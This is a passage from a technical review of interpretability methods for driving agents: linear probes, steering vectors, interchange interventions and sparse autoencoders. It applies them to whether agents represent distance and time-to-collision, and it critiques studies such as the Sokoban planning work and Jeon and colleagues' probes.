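Suppose the probe predicts TTC in seconds and |w| = 0.5. To make the probe read 2 seconds for a car that is 5 seconds from impact, Δ has to be −3 seconds, so the added vector has a length of 3/0.5 = 6. Whether that is large depends on how much the activations normally vary along w. If the probe's readings have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the activations have a standard deviation of 2/0.5 = 4 along w, and the added vector is 1.5 standard deviations long, which is not unusual. If the readings have a standard deviation of only 0.5 seconds, the same vector is 6 standard deviations long. The decoder then receives activations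 unlike any it received in training, and its response is weak evidence of how the agent normally drives.

(If the researcher rescaled the activations before fitting the probe, the vector applies to the rescaled activations. To convert it, the researcher multiplies each entry by that activation's original standard deviation.)

Steering along the shortest vector can give a misleading result. In the earlier example with two activations, w points along the first activation only, so steering along w leaves the second unchanged. In a real scene, a larger distance would raise both. If the decoder uses only the second activation, steering along w will have no effect, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the agent ignores distance. Adding Δ·c/(w·c) changes both activations. For an ordinary regression probe, this is also the smallest vector that shifts the reading by Δ, relative to the activations'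 normal variation.

If a lower represented TTC makes the agent favour SLOWER, several controls help to show that TTC is the reason:

- **Random directions.** The researcher adds vectors of equal length in many random directions. The TTC vector should have a clearly larger effect than nearly all of them.
- **A dose-response curve.** The researcher tries a range of values for Δ, including positive ones. The preference for SLOWER should rise steadily as Δ falls. If the agent normally starts to brake at a TTC of 4 seconds, a car 6 seconds away should need a push of about −2 seconds.
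- **Really moving the other car.** With a 30 m gap and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the researcher can bring TTC down from 5 seconds to 2 by shrinking the gap to 12 m or by raising the closing speed to 15 m/s. If the agent uses TTC, both changes and the steering should have roughly the same effect on the action values.
- **Other quantities.** Probes for distance, closing speed and the number of cars should give the same readings before and after.
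- **Later layers and whole episodes.** A probe on a later layer should also read the new TTC, and the agent should actually drive differently, not just assign slightly different values to its actions.

The fourth control often fails at first because the probes' weights overlap. If the weights for TTC and distance have a cosine similarity of 0.8, steering TTC also shifts the distance reading. To avoid this, the researcher can steer along only the part of w that is perpendicular to the distance weights. This part has length 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the added vector must have length 3/0.3 = 10 instead of 6.

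The more precisely steering isolates TTC, the less the activations resemble those of a real scene. For example, no real car is 30 m away, closing at 6 m/s and 2 seconds from impact. It seems sensible to report results both with and without this correction.

### Interchange

An interchange takes the new value from a real scene. The researcher runs the agent on a source scene, saves the activations, runs the agent on a base scene, and overwrites one component with its saved value. The component might be one attention head's output or the activations' position along a single direction. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activations are

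h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Replacing the whole pooled ego vector would show nothing, because the decoder receives no other input and the agent would act as it did in the source scene.

An interchange can distinguish TTC from distance if the scenes are chosen well. In the base scene, the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 3 m/s, so TTC is 10 seconds. In the source scene, the gap is 15 m and the closing speed is 6 m/s, so TTC is 2.5 seconds. If the copied component carries distance, the agent now combines a gap of 15 m with its original closing speed of 3 m/s, and should act as it does at a TTC of 5 seconds. If the component carries TTC, the agent should act as it does at 2.5 seconds. An agent that brakes when TTC is below 4 seconds will brake only if the component carries TTC.

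This pair does not separate distance from closing speed, since copying a closing speed of 6 m/s into the base scene also gives 30/6 = 5 seconds. Two more pairs from the same four scenes solve this. The last three columns show the TTC at which the agent should act, depending on what the component carries:

| Base scene | Source scene | TTC | Distance | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m at 3 m/s | 15 m at 6 m/s | 2.5 s (brakes) | 5 s | 5 s |
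| 30 m at 6 m/s | 15 m at 3 m/s | 5 s | 2.5 s (brakes) | 10 s |
| 15 m at 3 m/s | 30 m at 6 m/s | 5 s | 10 s | 2.5 s (brakes) |

In the second and third rows, the agent does not brake in either scene before the interchange. If it brakes afterwards, it must have combined the distance from one scene with the closing speed from the other.

The predictions assume that the intact agent uses TTC to decide when to brake. An agent that brakes within 15 m would also brake in the first row if the component represented distance. The researcher should therefore first run the unaltered agent at 15 m and 3 m/s, where TTC is 5 seconds. An agent that brakes within 15 m will brake there, but one that brakes at a TTC of 4 seconds will not.

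Another weakness of the first row is that the agent brakes in the source scene, so the copied component might carry the decision to brake instead of TTC. Scenes with two cars can rule this out. Suppose the left car is 10 seconds away and the right car 2.5 seconds away in the base scene, so the agent brakes. In the source scene, the left car is 8 seconds away and the right car 10 seconds away, and the agent does not brake. After the interchange, the agent should keep braking for the right car if the component carries only the left car's TTC, but stop braking if it carries the decision.

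### Learning which part to copy

The direction that represents time-to-collision may not correspond to a single activation or head, and the direction the probe finds may not be the one the decoder uses. Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search in 2023 to find the right directions by training. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

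The researcher writes a simple model of the agent, such as "calculate TTC, then brake if it is below 4 seconds". For any base and source scene, this model predicts what the agent should do after an interchange of TTC. The search starts from an arbitrary direction (or several perpendicular ones) and performs the interchange on many pairs of scenes. It keeps the agent's weights frozen and adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the agent's actions match the predictions as often as possible. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the action matches the prediction.

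Because the direction is trained to produce the predicted behaviour, it can do so without representing the value being tested. Wu and colleagues warn that a direction trained on a single pair may fit only that pair, and may simply make the network return the source's answer. They recommend training on many pairs and testing on separate ones. For a driving agent, the pairs should include many scenes with two cars, so that copying the source's action gives the wrong answer.

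### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an interchange can have exactly the predicted effect even when the network does not normally use the copied direction.

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The input affects the output only through the third unit.

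If the base input is 10 and the source input is 2, the first unit is 8 lower in the source run. An interchange along a direction that mixes the first two units equally splits this difference between them, changing their values from 10 and 0 to 6 and −4. The output becomes 2 × (−4) + 10 = 2, as if the interchange had replaced the base's value with the source's. But the third unit still holds 10, and the interchange changed the output through the second unit, which the network never uses.

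Makelov and colleagues check whether a direction relies on a dormant pathway by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the next layer and repeating the interchange with what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the direction probably relies on one.

The researchers tried this on GPT-2 Small, a language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used alignment search to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, then measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that an interchange removed. A result above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

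| Where they searched | Direction found | After removing the part with no effect | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one layer's feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Main stream of activations after that layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the feed-forward block fails the test. Copying the block's entire activations slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name, so it is suspicious that copying one direction within them had the opposite effect. The direction in the main stream passes. Everything earlier layers contribute at that position has to go through the main stream, which makes a hidden alternative route less likely.

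Wu and colleagues object to calling any of this an illusion. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction may well include some of that variation. They apply the test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which clearly carries the input's value to the output. With inputs of 1 and 5, copying that unit changes the output from 1 to 5. After removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, copying changes the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject a good direction.

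That counterexample is weaker than it looks. It leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than 1, but the interchange formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, which weakens Wu and colleagues' point, although they say rescaling would strengthen it. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has a single output and only one line of activations affects that output. The three-unit network is too small to show whether the test works.

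Wu and colleagues' other objection is more convincing. Copying the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself. The two groups agree about the main stream, where Wu and colleagues' search reached an accuracy of 70%.

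The intersection agent's pooled ego vector plays a similar role to the main stream, so it is the safest place for an interchange. The researcher should run Makelov and colleagues' test on any interchange inside the encoder's or decoder's hidden layers, and compare the result with copying the whole layer.

### Backup copies

An intervention can also fail to change behaviour even though the agent uses the quantity. The network may store TTC in two places, so erasing one copy leaves the other. It may also recalculate TTC in a later layer from distance and closing speed. Or a normally inactive component may take over when another is disabled, a possibility that Makelov and colleagues mention and that McGrath and colleagues found in language models.

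If changing the represented time-to-collision (TTC) doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the network may still be getting TTC from a second source. To check for this, the researcher fits a new probe to each later layer while the intervention is running. If TTC has become readable again, the network has a second source, and intervening on both places at once should change the agent's behaviour much more than intervening on either alone. Without this check, a null result is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't use TTC.

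### The Sokoban study

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of how to combine these steps. The researchers tested whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game. It does three rounds of processing before each move, and each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

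The first step was to fit linear probes. For each square, one probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 more from separate levels. They did far better than the same probes on the raw grid. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well barely helped, which suggests that the agent stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

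The second step was to watch the plan form. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five moves, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of processing. They also probed the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The plan became decodable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time. This is only a correlation, since many abilities improve early in training. The intersection agent has no memory, so the equivalent step is to decode TTC at each layer and at several points during training.

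In the third step, to steer the agent, the team built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The team added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from random probes.

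| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are persuasive because the agent still had to solve the level, which an agent with scrambled activations would rarely do. Success rates for the agent's route varied widely across the five random probes used as a control, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so at least some random vectors must have worked quite often. A researcher who tried only one random vector could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

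Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the push, which succeeded less often when it was too weak or too strong. Steering more squares along the long route helped when the push was weak and hurt when it was strong, probably because a strong push on many squares moved the activations too far from anything the network normally produces.

In a further 200 levels, the agent always failed because it immediately pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed to enter. Adding the right probe vectors enabled it to solve levels of this kind. This is strong evidence, since damaging a network seldom improves its play. In the second layer, however, steering the box's direction worked no better than adding a random vector, although steering the agent's own path worked well there.

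Testing for TTC is harder for two reasons. First, the Sokoban probes predict the agent's own future moves, which are bound to be closely related to its behaviour, whereas TTC describes the traffic. Second, the Sokoban agent keeps separate numbers for each square, so the researchers knew where to intervene, but the pooled ego vector mixes all the cars together.

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, an informal blog project, shows how the same sequence can fail at the last step. Two agents had to reach their goals through three corridors without colliding, and neither knew which corridor the other would take. A linear probe on one agent's activations predicted its partner's corridor, and its score rose from chance (0.344) to 0.903 within five steps. But adding the probe's vector barely changed what the agent did. Its action probabilities shifted slightly, and the shift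 was larger than with a random vector for only one of the three corridors.

The author suspects that the policy reads a different direction from the one the probe found. The post reports only one strength of push, so the push may also have been too weak. Adding the difference between the average activations for two corridors, at several strengths, would have tested both explanations.

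## What tests have found in agents that are given vehicle positions

Jeon and colleagues come closest to testing whether a driving agent computes distance. They probed three networks for predictions of where other vehicles would be a few seconds later, then altered those predictions inside the networks and checked whether the networks' plans changed. Two other studies used similar methods on simpler quantities: the speed of a single road user, and whether another car is waiting at a junction.

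### Three networks and a coarse target

The first network was trained by behaviour cloning, to copy the recorded actions of human drivers. The second was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, SMART, predicts the paths of up to 32 vehicles at once but does not drive any of them.

The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded 9-second traffic scenes. For the two driving networks, Jeon and colleagues left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator could not handle, leaving about 90,000. They varied the number of training scenes from 100 to 80,000 for the behaviour-cloning network and from 100 to 10,000 for the reinforcement-learning network, to find out whether better driving comes with better predictions.

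For the probe, they divided a 100 m × 100 m area around the ego vehicle into 8 × 8 cells, each 12.5 m wide. A linear classifier was trained to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later.

The correct cell gives only a rough distance. Four cells meet at the ego vehicle, and each covers distances from 0 to 17.7 m. Even a probe that always predicts the correct cell could not distinguish a car 2 m away from one 15 m away in the same cell.

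The cell gives even less information about TTC. The grid is centred on the ego vehicle's position at the moment of prediction, so the correct cell doesn't depend on the ego vehicle's speed. Suppose a lead vehicle is 30 m ahead and travels at 14 m/s. In one second it will be 44 m ahead of the ego vehicle's present position, in the cell that runs from 37.5 to 50 m. That cell is correct whether the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s, which gives a TTC of 5 seconds, or at 14 m/s, in which case the gap never closes.

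Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their cells are coarse and may blur fine-grained behaviour. They suggest continuous probes as a next step.

### Gains over the raw inputs

They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of the probe's predictions for a cell that are correct with the share of vehicles ending up in that cell that the probe finds. They averaged F1 over the cells with equal weight so that the busiest cells would not dominate. Random guessing would score about 1.6% if all 64 cells were equally common.

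The table shows how many percentage points higher the probe on the activations scored than the same probe on the raw inputs, and the share of unseen test drives that ended in a collision with another vehicle.

| Training scenes | Cloning: gain at 1 s | Cloning: gain at 4 s | Cloning: collisions | RL: gain at 1 s | RL: gain at 4 s | RL: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 18.3% | 4.9 | 5.7 | 9.1% |
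| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 10.7% | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 7.3% | 5.6 | −0.8 | 2.3% |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 7.3% | – | – | – |

For behaviour cloning, the gain at 1 second and the collision rate improve and level off together. An earlier workshop paper by Jeon, Kim and colleagues, *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, found a similar pattern. Collisions and the probe's errors for other vehicles both kept falling up to 10,000 scenes, although progress towards the goal stopped improving after about 1,000.

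This pattern does not hold for reinforcement learning. As the number of scenes rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the collision rate fell by more than half, while the gain shrank at 1 second and disappeared at 4 seconds. The agent evidently did not need more readable predictions of position to crash less. Jeon and colleagues think it gradually puts more emphasis on its own path. It might also replace positions with something more directly useful for its decisions, such as TTC, but nobody probed for that.

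The absolute scores were low. For behaviour cloning, F1 stayed below 10% at every scale, although the probe for the ego vehicle's own future cell scored above 50%. The gains were larger for vehicles that drove straight than for those that turned or reversed. SMART did about as well as the best behaviour-cloning networks at 1 second and kept its advantage over the raw inputs at longer horizons.

The raw-input baseline is lower than one would expect. At 10,000 scenes, the behaviour-cloning probe scored below 10% and beat the baseline by 7 points, so the baseline scored below 3%. Yet a linear classifier can easily turn a position into a cell. If **p** is the position and **c** is the centre of a cell, the classifier can give that cell the score

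2**c**·**p** − |**c**|²

This is highest for the cell whose centre is nearest to **p**, for the same reason that an attention head can rank cars by distance. A stationary car will be in the same place one second later, so a linear probe given its relative position should predict its location almost perfectly.

There are at least two possible explanations. The inputs may not include the surrounding vehicles' current positions, since the paper lists each vehicle's speed, size, collision state and "goal position", but not its current position. This omission may be a slip, because the paper also describes the inputs as a view centred on the ego vehicle. If the inputs do include positions, the probe may have failed to fit them. For example, if the software stores positions as small fractions, the probe needs very large weights, which gradient descent may take a long time to reach. In that case,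 part of the gain comes from the scale of the activations, which makes them easier to fit, and has little to do with what the network calculates.

Jeon and colleagues do not report probes on untrained copies either, so the gain may not come from training.

### Near vehicles and far ones

Some vehicles matter more for safety than others, so Jeon and colleagues checked whether the probe gained more for vehicles that would be close to the ego vehicle one second later. They measured the gain as the extra probability that the probe on the activations gave to the correct cell.

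After training on 100 scenes, the gain was only weakly related to future distance. After 10,000 or 80,000 scenes, it was clearly larger for vehicles that would be near. But among nearby vehicles, the networks encoded those that were moving away as well as those that were approaching.

A network that encodes near vehicles better than far ones must treat them differently, so this is some evidence of sensitivity to distance. The architecture alone could produce part of the effect. For example, a layer that compresses large numbers will make the coordinates of distant cars harder to tell apart, even without training. But the relation was weak in the networks trained on 100 scenes, which had the same architecture, so training probably contributed.

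The finding is mild evidence against these networks tracking TTC. An agent that tracked TTC would probably encode approaching cars more precisely than receding ones, and these networks did not clearly do so.

### The last seconds before a crash

Jeon and colleagues also compared the probe's output shortly before crashes with its average over whole episodes. In the behaviour-cloning network, the signal was weak and spread out two to four seconds before impact, and became clearly concentrated around the ego vehicle only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, but it rarely crashed, so there was less to analyse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that both networks represent the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it.

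A network that encoded every car's position perfectly could produce a similar picture. A car approaching at 8 m/s is 32 m away four seconds before impact and 8 m away one second before. Averaging over crashes from many directions therefore spreads the early signal over many cells and concentrates the late signal in the few cells around the ego vehicle.

The sample also includes only crashes. If the network usually detects a dangerous car early and brakes in time, the analysis leaves those encounters out. The crashes would then be the cases in which it detected the car too late, and would be weak evidence of how it normally drives. A comparison with near misses at the same TTC would be more informative.

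### Driving with other vehicles removed

Jeon and colleagues also removed a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, the networks left the road more often and made less progress towards the goal, even though driving should get easier as the road empties. Performance dropped less for networks trained on more data.

An agent that used other cars only to estimate time-to-collision would not drive off an empty road. These networks may use other cars as a clue to where the road goes. They may also drive badly in unfamiliar scenes, since few recorded scenes contain a lone car.

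Deleting a car is an unreliable way to test whether the agent was reacting to its distance, because the change in the number of cars can also affect the agent's driving. Moving the car to a different distance is safer because the number of cars stays the same.

### Changing a predicted position

The intervention follows the Sokoban study, in which researchers steered an agent by adding a probe's weights to its activations. Let **g** be the 128 activations that represent one surrounding vehicle in an early layer. Jeon and colleagues replaced them with

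**g**′ = **g** + (α / |S|) Σₛ **w**ₗˢ

Here S is the set of time horizons, |S| is the number of horizons, and **w**ₗˢ is the probe's weight vector for the chosen cell l at horizon s. α sets the strength of the push. The formula adds the average weight vector for the places where the vehicle is now supposed to go.

The rest of the network then ran as usual, and a second probe on a later layer read the ego vehicle's own planned position.

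The researchers used two settings, which they call adaptiveness and recovery. In the adaptiveness setting, they moved another vehicle's predicted position, typically into the ego vehicle's path, and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan changed appropriately. In the recovery setting, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved. They started with 100 scenes for each model and dropped unsuitable ones, such as those without other vehicles.

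| Model | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

All three totals are between 61% and 64%. Jeon and colleagues take this to suggest that predictions about surrounding vehicles causally affect the ego plan.

The main gap is that the paper gives no counts for a control. Its appendix shows a few examples in which the researchers used a random cell instead of the correct one. The ego plan stayed the same in some of them, but zigzagged in a SMART example. These examples don't show how often a random cell would produce the expected result by chance. In the Sokoban study, random vectors sent the agent along the intended route about 30% of the time. If the rate here were also 30%, 36 of 59 would be clearly better than chance, but if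 it were 50%, 36 of 59 could easily be luck.

The scoring is also unclear. The paper describes the totals as cases in which the ego plan changed. But the plan also changed in two of the SMART failures in the appendix, in the wrong direction, so the totals seem to include only changes that the researchers judged appropriate. The paper gives no explicit rule for that judgement. A scorer's expectations can influence the count when there is no such rule and the scorer knows which vector was added.

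Jeon and colleagues used a second probe to read the ego vehicle's plan from activations, but they did not report whether the vehicle drove differently. A later layer may not use a changed plan, just as it may not use a changed prediction. Running the two driving networks on the altered activations would have shown whether the driving changed.

Even if these problems don't matter, the result would concern future position. Moving a car from the next lane into the ego vehicle's path changes its distance, closing speed and TTC all at once. An agent that only avoids cells another car is about to occupy would pass the test without computing any of the three.

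The behaviour-cloning network looks a little like an agent that only avoids occupied cells. It responded in 20 of 23 cases where the expected response was to change route and in 4 of 5 where it was to slow down, but in only 4 of 15 where it was to speed up. An agent that only avoids occupied cells has no reason to speed up when the car ahead moves further away, whereas one that weighs TTC often should.

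The other two models were more balanced. The reinforcement-learning agent sped up in 11 of 16 cases and slowed down in 9 of 16, while SMART sped up in 13 of 18 and slowed down in 8 of 9. (The separate counts for SMART add up to 34 of 50, but the total for the same setting is 33 of 51, so one of the tables contains an error.) With so few cases of each kind, these differences are only weak evidence.

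### Speed inside forecasting networks

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2025) studied Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, three networks that forecast where road users will go. All three are transformers, which rely heavily on attention layers. They receive a road user's recent positions, heading, speed and acceleration, along with a map and the states of the traffic lights.

Taş and Wagner trained linear classifiers to read four features of the road user from the activations:

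- speed: low (below 25 km/h), moderate, high (above 50 km/h) or backwards
- acceleration: accelerating, decelerating or constant
- direction: left, right, straight or stationary
- type: vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist

For RedMotion on the Waymo data, the speed classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 62% for always answering "low". Accuracy was around 80% for acceleration and direction and nearly perfect for type. But speed and acceleration are inputs to these networks, and the study has no baseline classifiers trained on the raw inputs, so the results show only that the networks retain the features.

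Taş and Wagner also ran a steering experiment with what they call a control vector for speed. To build it, they recorded the network's activations for slow and fast road users, subtracted one set from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. When the network made a forecast, they multiplied this direction by a strength τ and added the result to the activations. A negative τ should make the network forecast slower motion, and a positive τ faster motion.

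### Refining the vector with a sparse autoencoder

They then tried to improve the vector with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites a list of activations **h** as a list of features **s**, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

**s** = ReLU(W_enc(**h** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc)

**ĥ** = W_dec **s** + **b**_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants **b** to keep **ĥ** close to **h**, with a penalty on the sum of the features.

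The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few features. Suppose there are two activations, with values 3 and 4, and the decoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. It could also rebuild them as 5 times the third direction, for a penalty of only 5. Training therefore favours using the third direction alone. If the network stores speed in that direction, the autoencoder has found it without being trained on speed labels.

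The researcher could train an autoencoder on the intersection agent's pooled ego vector and check whether any feature follows time-to-collision (TTC) over the crossed scenes. The main advantage is that an autoencoder, unlike a linear probe, is never given the true TTC during training, so a match would be harder to dismiss as something the probe learned from those labels. With hundreds of features, some will match moderately well by chance, so the researcher would still need to run the same test on untrained copies of the agent. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the activations and may spread TTC over several features.

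Taş and Wagner used autoencoders to encode the activations for slow and fast road users. They found the main direction of the differences between the resulting features and decoded it back into activations. They tried 16 to 512 features, and 128, the same as the number of activations, worked best.

(Their formula for the last step adds the decoder's constant **b**_dec. A constant cancels when one subtracts two decoded lists of activations, so anyone who reuses the formula should probably leave it out. Otherwise every control vector gets the same extra push.)

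### How the forecasts responded

The forecast speed followed τ closely. For relative speed changes within ±50%, the correlation with τ was 0.988 for the plain vector and 0.993 for the refined one. With the refined vector, a τ of −50 cut the forecast speed by about 50%.

Taş and Wagner also report that R² rose from 0.969 to 0.984. R² seems to depend on the scale of τ as well as on how linear the response is. A vector from another kind of autoencoder had a correlation of 0.991 but an R² of −0.057, because it worked at values of τ about a hundred times smaller. The correlations are therefore a better guide, and they show that the autoencoder helped only slightly.

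The response was much poorer on a second dataset, Argoverse 2, where the speed classifier was 75.3% accurate and the correlation was 0.877. The plain vector reduced the forecast speed by at most 3%.

The Waymo results are good evidence that the networks use the direction, because the effect appears in the network's output, has the right sign for both positive and negative pushes, and grows steadily as the push gets stronger. There is no comparison with random vectors, but a random vector would be unlikely to produce such a regular response. Taş and Wagner also ran a practical test in which they altered the Waymo recordings so that everyone drove at about half speed. Steering with a τ of −50 reduced the network's average position error on these recordings from 3.27 to 1.17.

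The direction may not represent speed alone. The angle between the plain vectors for speed and acceleration was only 11.5°, and the speed vector was 10.9° from the one that leads from pedestrians to vehicles. Pushing along the speed vector therefore pushes along the other two almost as much. Removing the part of the speed vector that overlaps with acceleration would leave only a fifth of its length (sin 11.5° = 0.20). The autoencoder increased this overlap slightly, reducing the angle between the speed and acceleration vectors to 9.5°.

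None of the four features relates two vehicles. In RedMotion, Taş and Wagner examined a part of the network that receives only the motion of the road user whose path it is predicting. Like the intersection agent's encoder with absolute coordinates, that part can't contain the gap to another car. Wagner's 2026 dissertation, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, extends this work and again gives speed, direction and type as examples of such features. To look for distance or TTC in these networks, a researcher would have to probe a later layer that combines information about several road users.

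### A hidden car at a junction

The experiments in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* are older and simpler, but they measured what the agents did. In the first, up to five cars drive through a junction on a grid. Each car's network receives the car's location and whether each of the eight neighbouring cells is occupied, then chooses to go or stop. After training, the cars collided less than 1% of the time.

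The researchers then ran tests with two cars and altered the inputs of one so that it could never detect the other. Only 86% of these trials ended without a collision.

Next, they used their non-linear probe for a car next to the junction to restore the missing information. At each time step, they changed the blinded car's activations in up to 50 small steps, each moving the probe's output closer to the correct value. The median success rate across five trained teams rose above 99%, about the same as with intact inputs.

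If the changed activations merely made the blinded car stop too often, it could avoid collisions and reach 99% without using any information about the other car. The experiment has no random-vector control to rule this out. Figures for how long the cars waited would also have helped.

A second experiment in the same paper partly answers this objection. A "parent" has to walk across a 5 × 5 grid to a "child" without bumping into obstacles. When the researchers hid the obstacles from the parent, about half of the attempts failed. Restoring this information with probes raised the success rate. Here, standing still would count as a failure, so the parent must have kept moving towards the child while avoiding at least some of the obstacles.

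The researchers also gave the child a false location, which it passed on to the parent. The parent then never found the child. Correcting the location inside the child's network raised the success rate to nearly 80%. However, the researchers used the same starting positions in every trial, so the result may show only that the method works for one location.

The researchers also found signs of backup copies in both the junction and the parent–child agents. Such copies can make an intervention fail even though the agent uses the information. To address this, they hid a random part of the activations from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn to use every copy. This often helped in the parent–child task, especially when they hid more than half of the activations. At the junction it made no difference, except that hiding 90% lowered the success rate to 94%.

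The network in the junction experiment doesn't need to compute distance. It receives the occupied cells directly as inputs, without other cars' speeds, and can do its task with a rule such as "stop if that cell is occupied".

### Which claims the studies reach

The table gives the strongest claim that each study supports for distance and for TTC.

| Study | What it tested | Distance | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
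| Jeon and colleagues | The 12.5 m cell that another vehicle will occupy in 1 to 4 s | Decodable, but weakly and only as a coarse future position | None |
| Taş and Wagner | The speed, acceleration, direction and type of one road user | None | None |
| *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* | Whether another car is next to the junction | None | None |

Jeon and colleagues do not show that their networks compute distance, because their raw-input baseline is doubtful and they did not compare the networks with untrained copies. Their intervention suggests that the networks use predicted positions, but it changes distance and TTC together, so it can't show that the networks use either one. The other two studies make a reasonable case that their networks use the quantity tested, but neither study tested distance or TTC.

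## What tests have found in agents that work from sensors

An agent that receives vehicle positions can calculate distance directly, but one that receives a camera image has to infer it from how the scene looks, because the pixels contain only brightness and colour. Several properties of an image change with distance, and a probe can score well by detecting any of them.

### How an image gives distance away

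In a camera image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, an object of width w at distance d spans about 960w/d pixels. A car 2 m wide spans 64 pixels at 30 m and 128 pixels at 15 m, so apparent size indicates distance well as long as every vehicle is about 2 m wide. But a truck 2.5 m wide spans 64 pixels at 37.5 m, and a probe that uses only apparent size will estimate its distance as 30 m.

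Position in the image is another cue. On a flat road, a car's tyres meet the ground 960h/d pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height. For a camera 1.5 m up, that is 48 pixels at 30 m and 96 pixels at 15 m, whatever the size of the car. The cue fails on hills and when braking makes the ego vehicle's nose dip. A dip of one degree moves the whole scene up by about 17 pixels, so a car 30 m away appears where a car 46 m away normally would.

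A probe can also score well by detecting the type of scene rather than distance. Suppose half of the images show queues at traffic lights, with an average gap of 10 m, and half show motorways, with an average gap of 50 m. Within each half, the gaps have a standard deviation of 5 m. A probe that can only tell queues from motorways will have an R² of 400/425 = 0.94. To detect this, the researcher should also report R² within each type of scene.

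Beating the raw-input baseline does little to rule out these explanations, because a linear fit on the pixels will usually predict distance badly. A colour image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million numbers, and none of them has a steady relation to distance. For example, a nearby car can darken or brighten the pixels it covers, depending on its colour.

Two other baselines are harder to beat. One is a fit on the width, height and bottom edge of the car's outline in the image, which a simulator can supply. All three are roughly proportional to 1/d, so inverse distance is the natural target. The other applies the same probe to the agent's image backbone, the general-purpose vision network that many driving agents start from, before any training on driving. If the probe recovers distance equally well there, learning to drive did not add that information.

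A single image doesn't show closing speed, but two images can give TTC through the visual expansion described earlier. If an object is s₁ pixels wide in one image and s₂ pixels wide in another taken Δt seconds later, its TTC at the second image is

TTC = Δt / (s₂/s₁ − 1)

If a car closes from 30 m to 27 m in half a second, its width in the image grows from 64 to 71.1 pixels, which gives a time-to-collision of 4.5 seconds. A one-pixel error in the second width changes the estimate to 3.9 or 5.2 seconds.

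### Distant objects are harder to read

A distant object covers few pixels, which leaves a network little to encode. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, measured how quickly this becomes a problem as distance increases. They studied five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. One of them, DriveFusionQA, has had extra training on driving.

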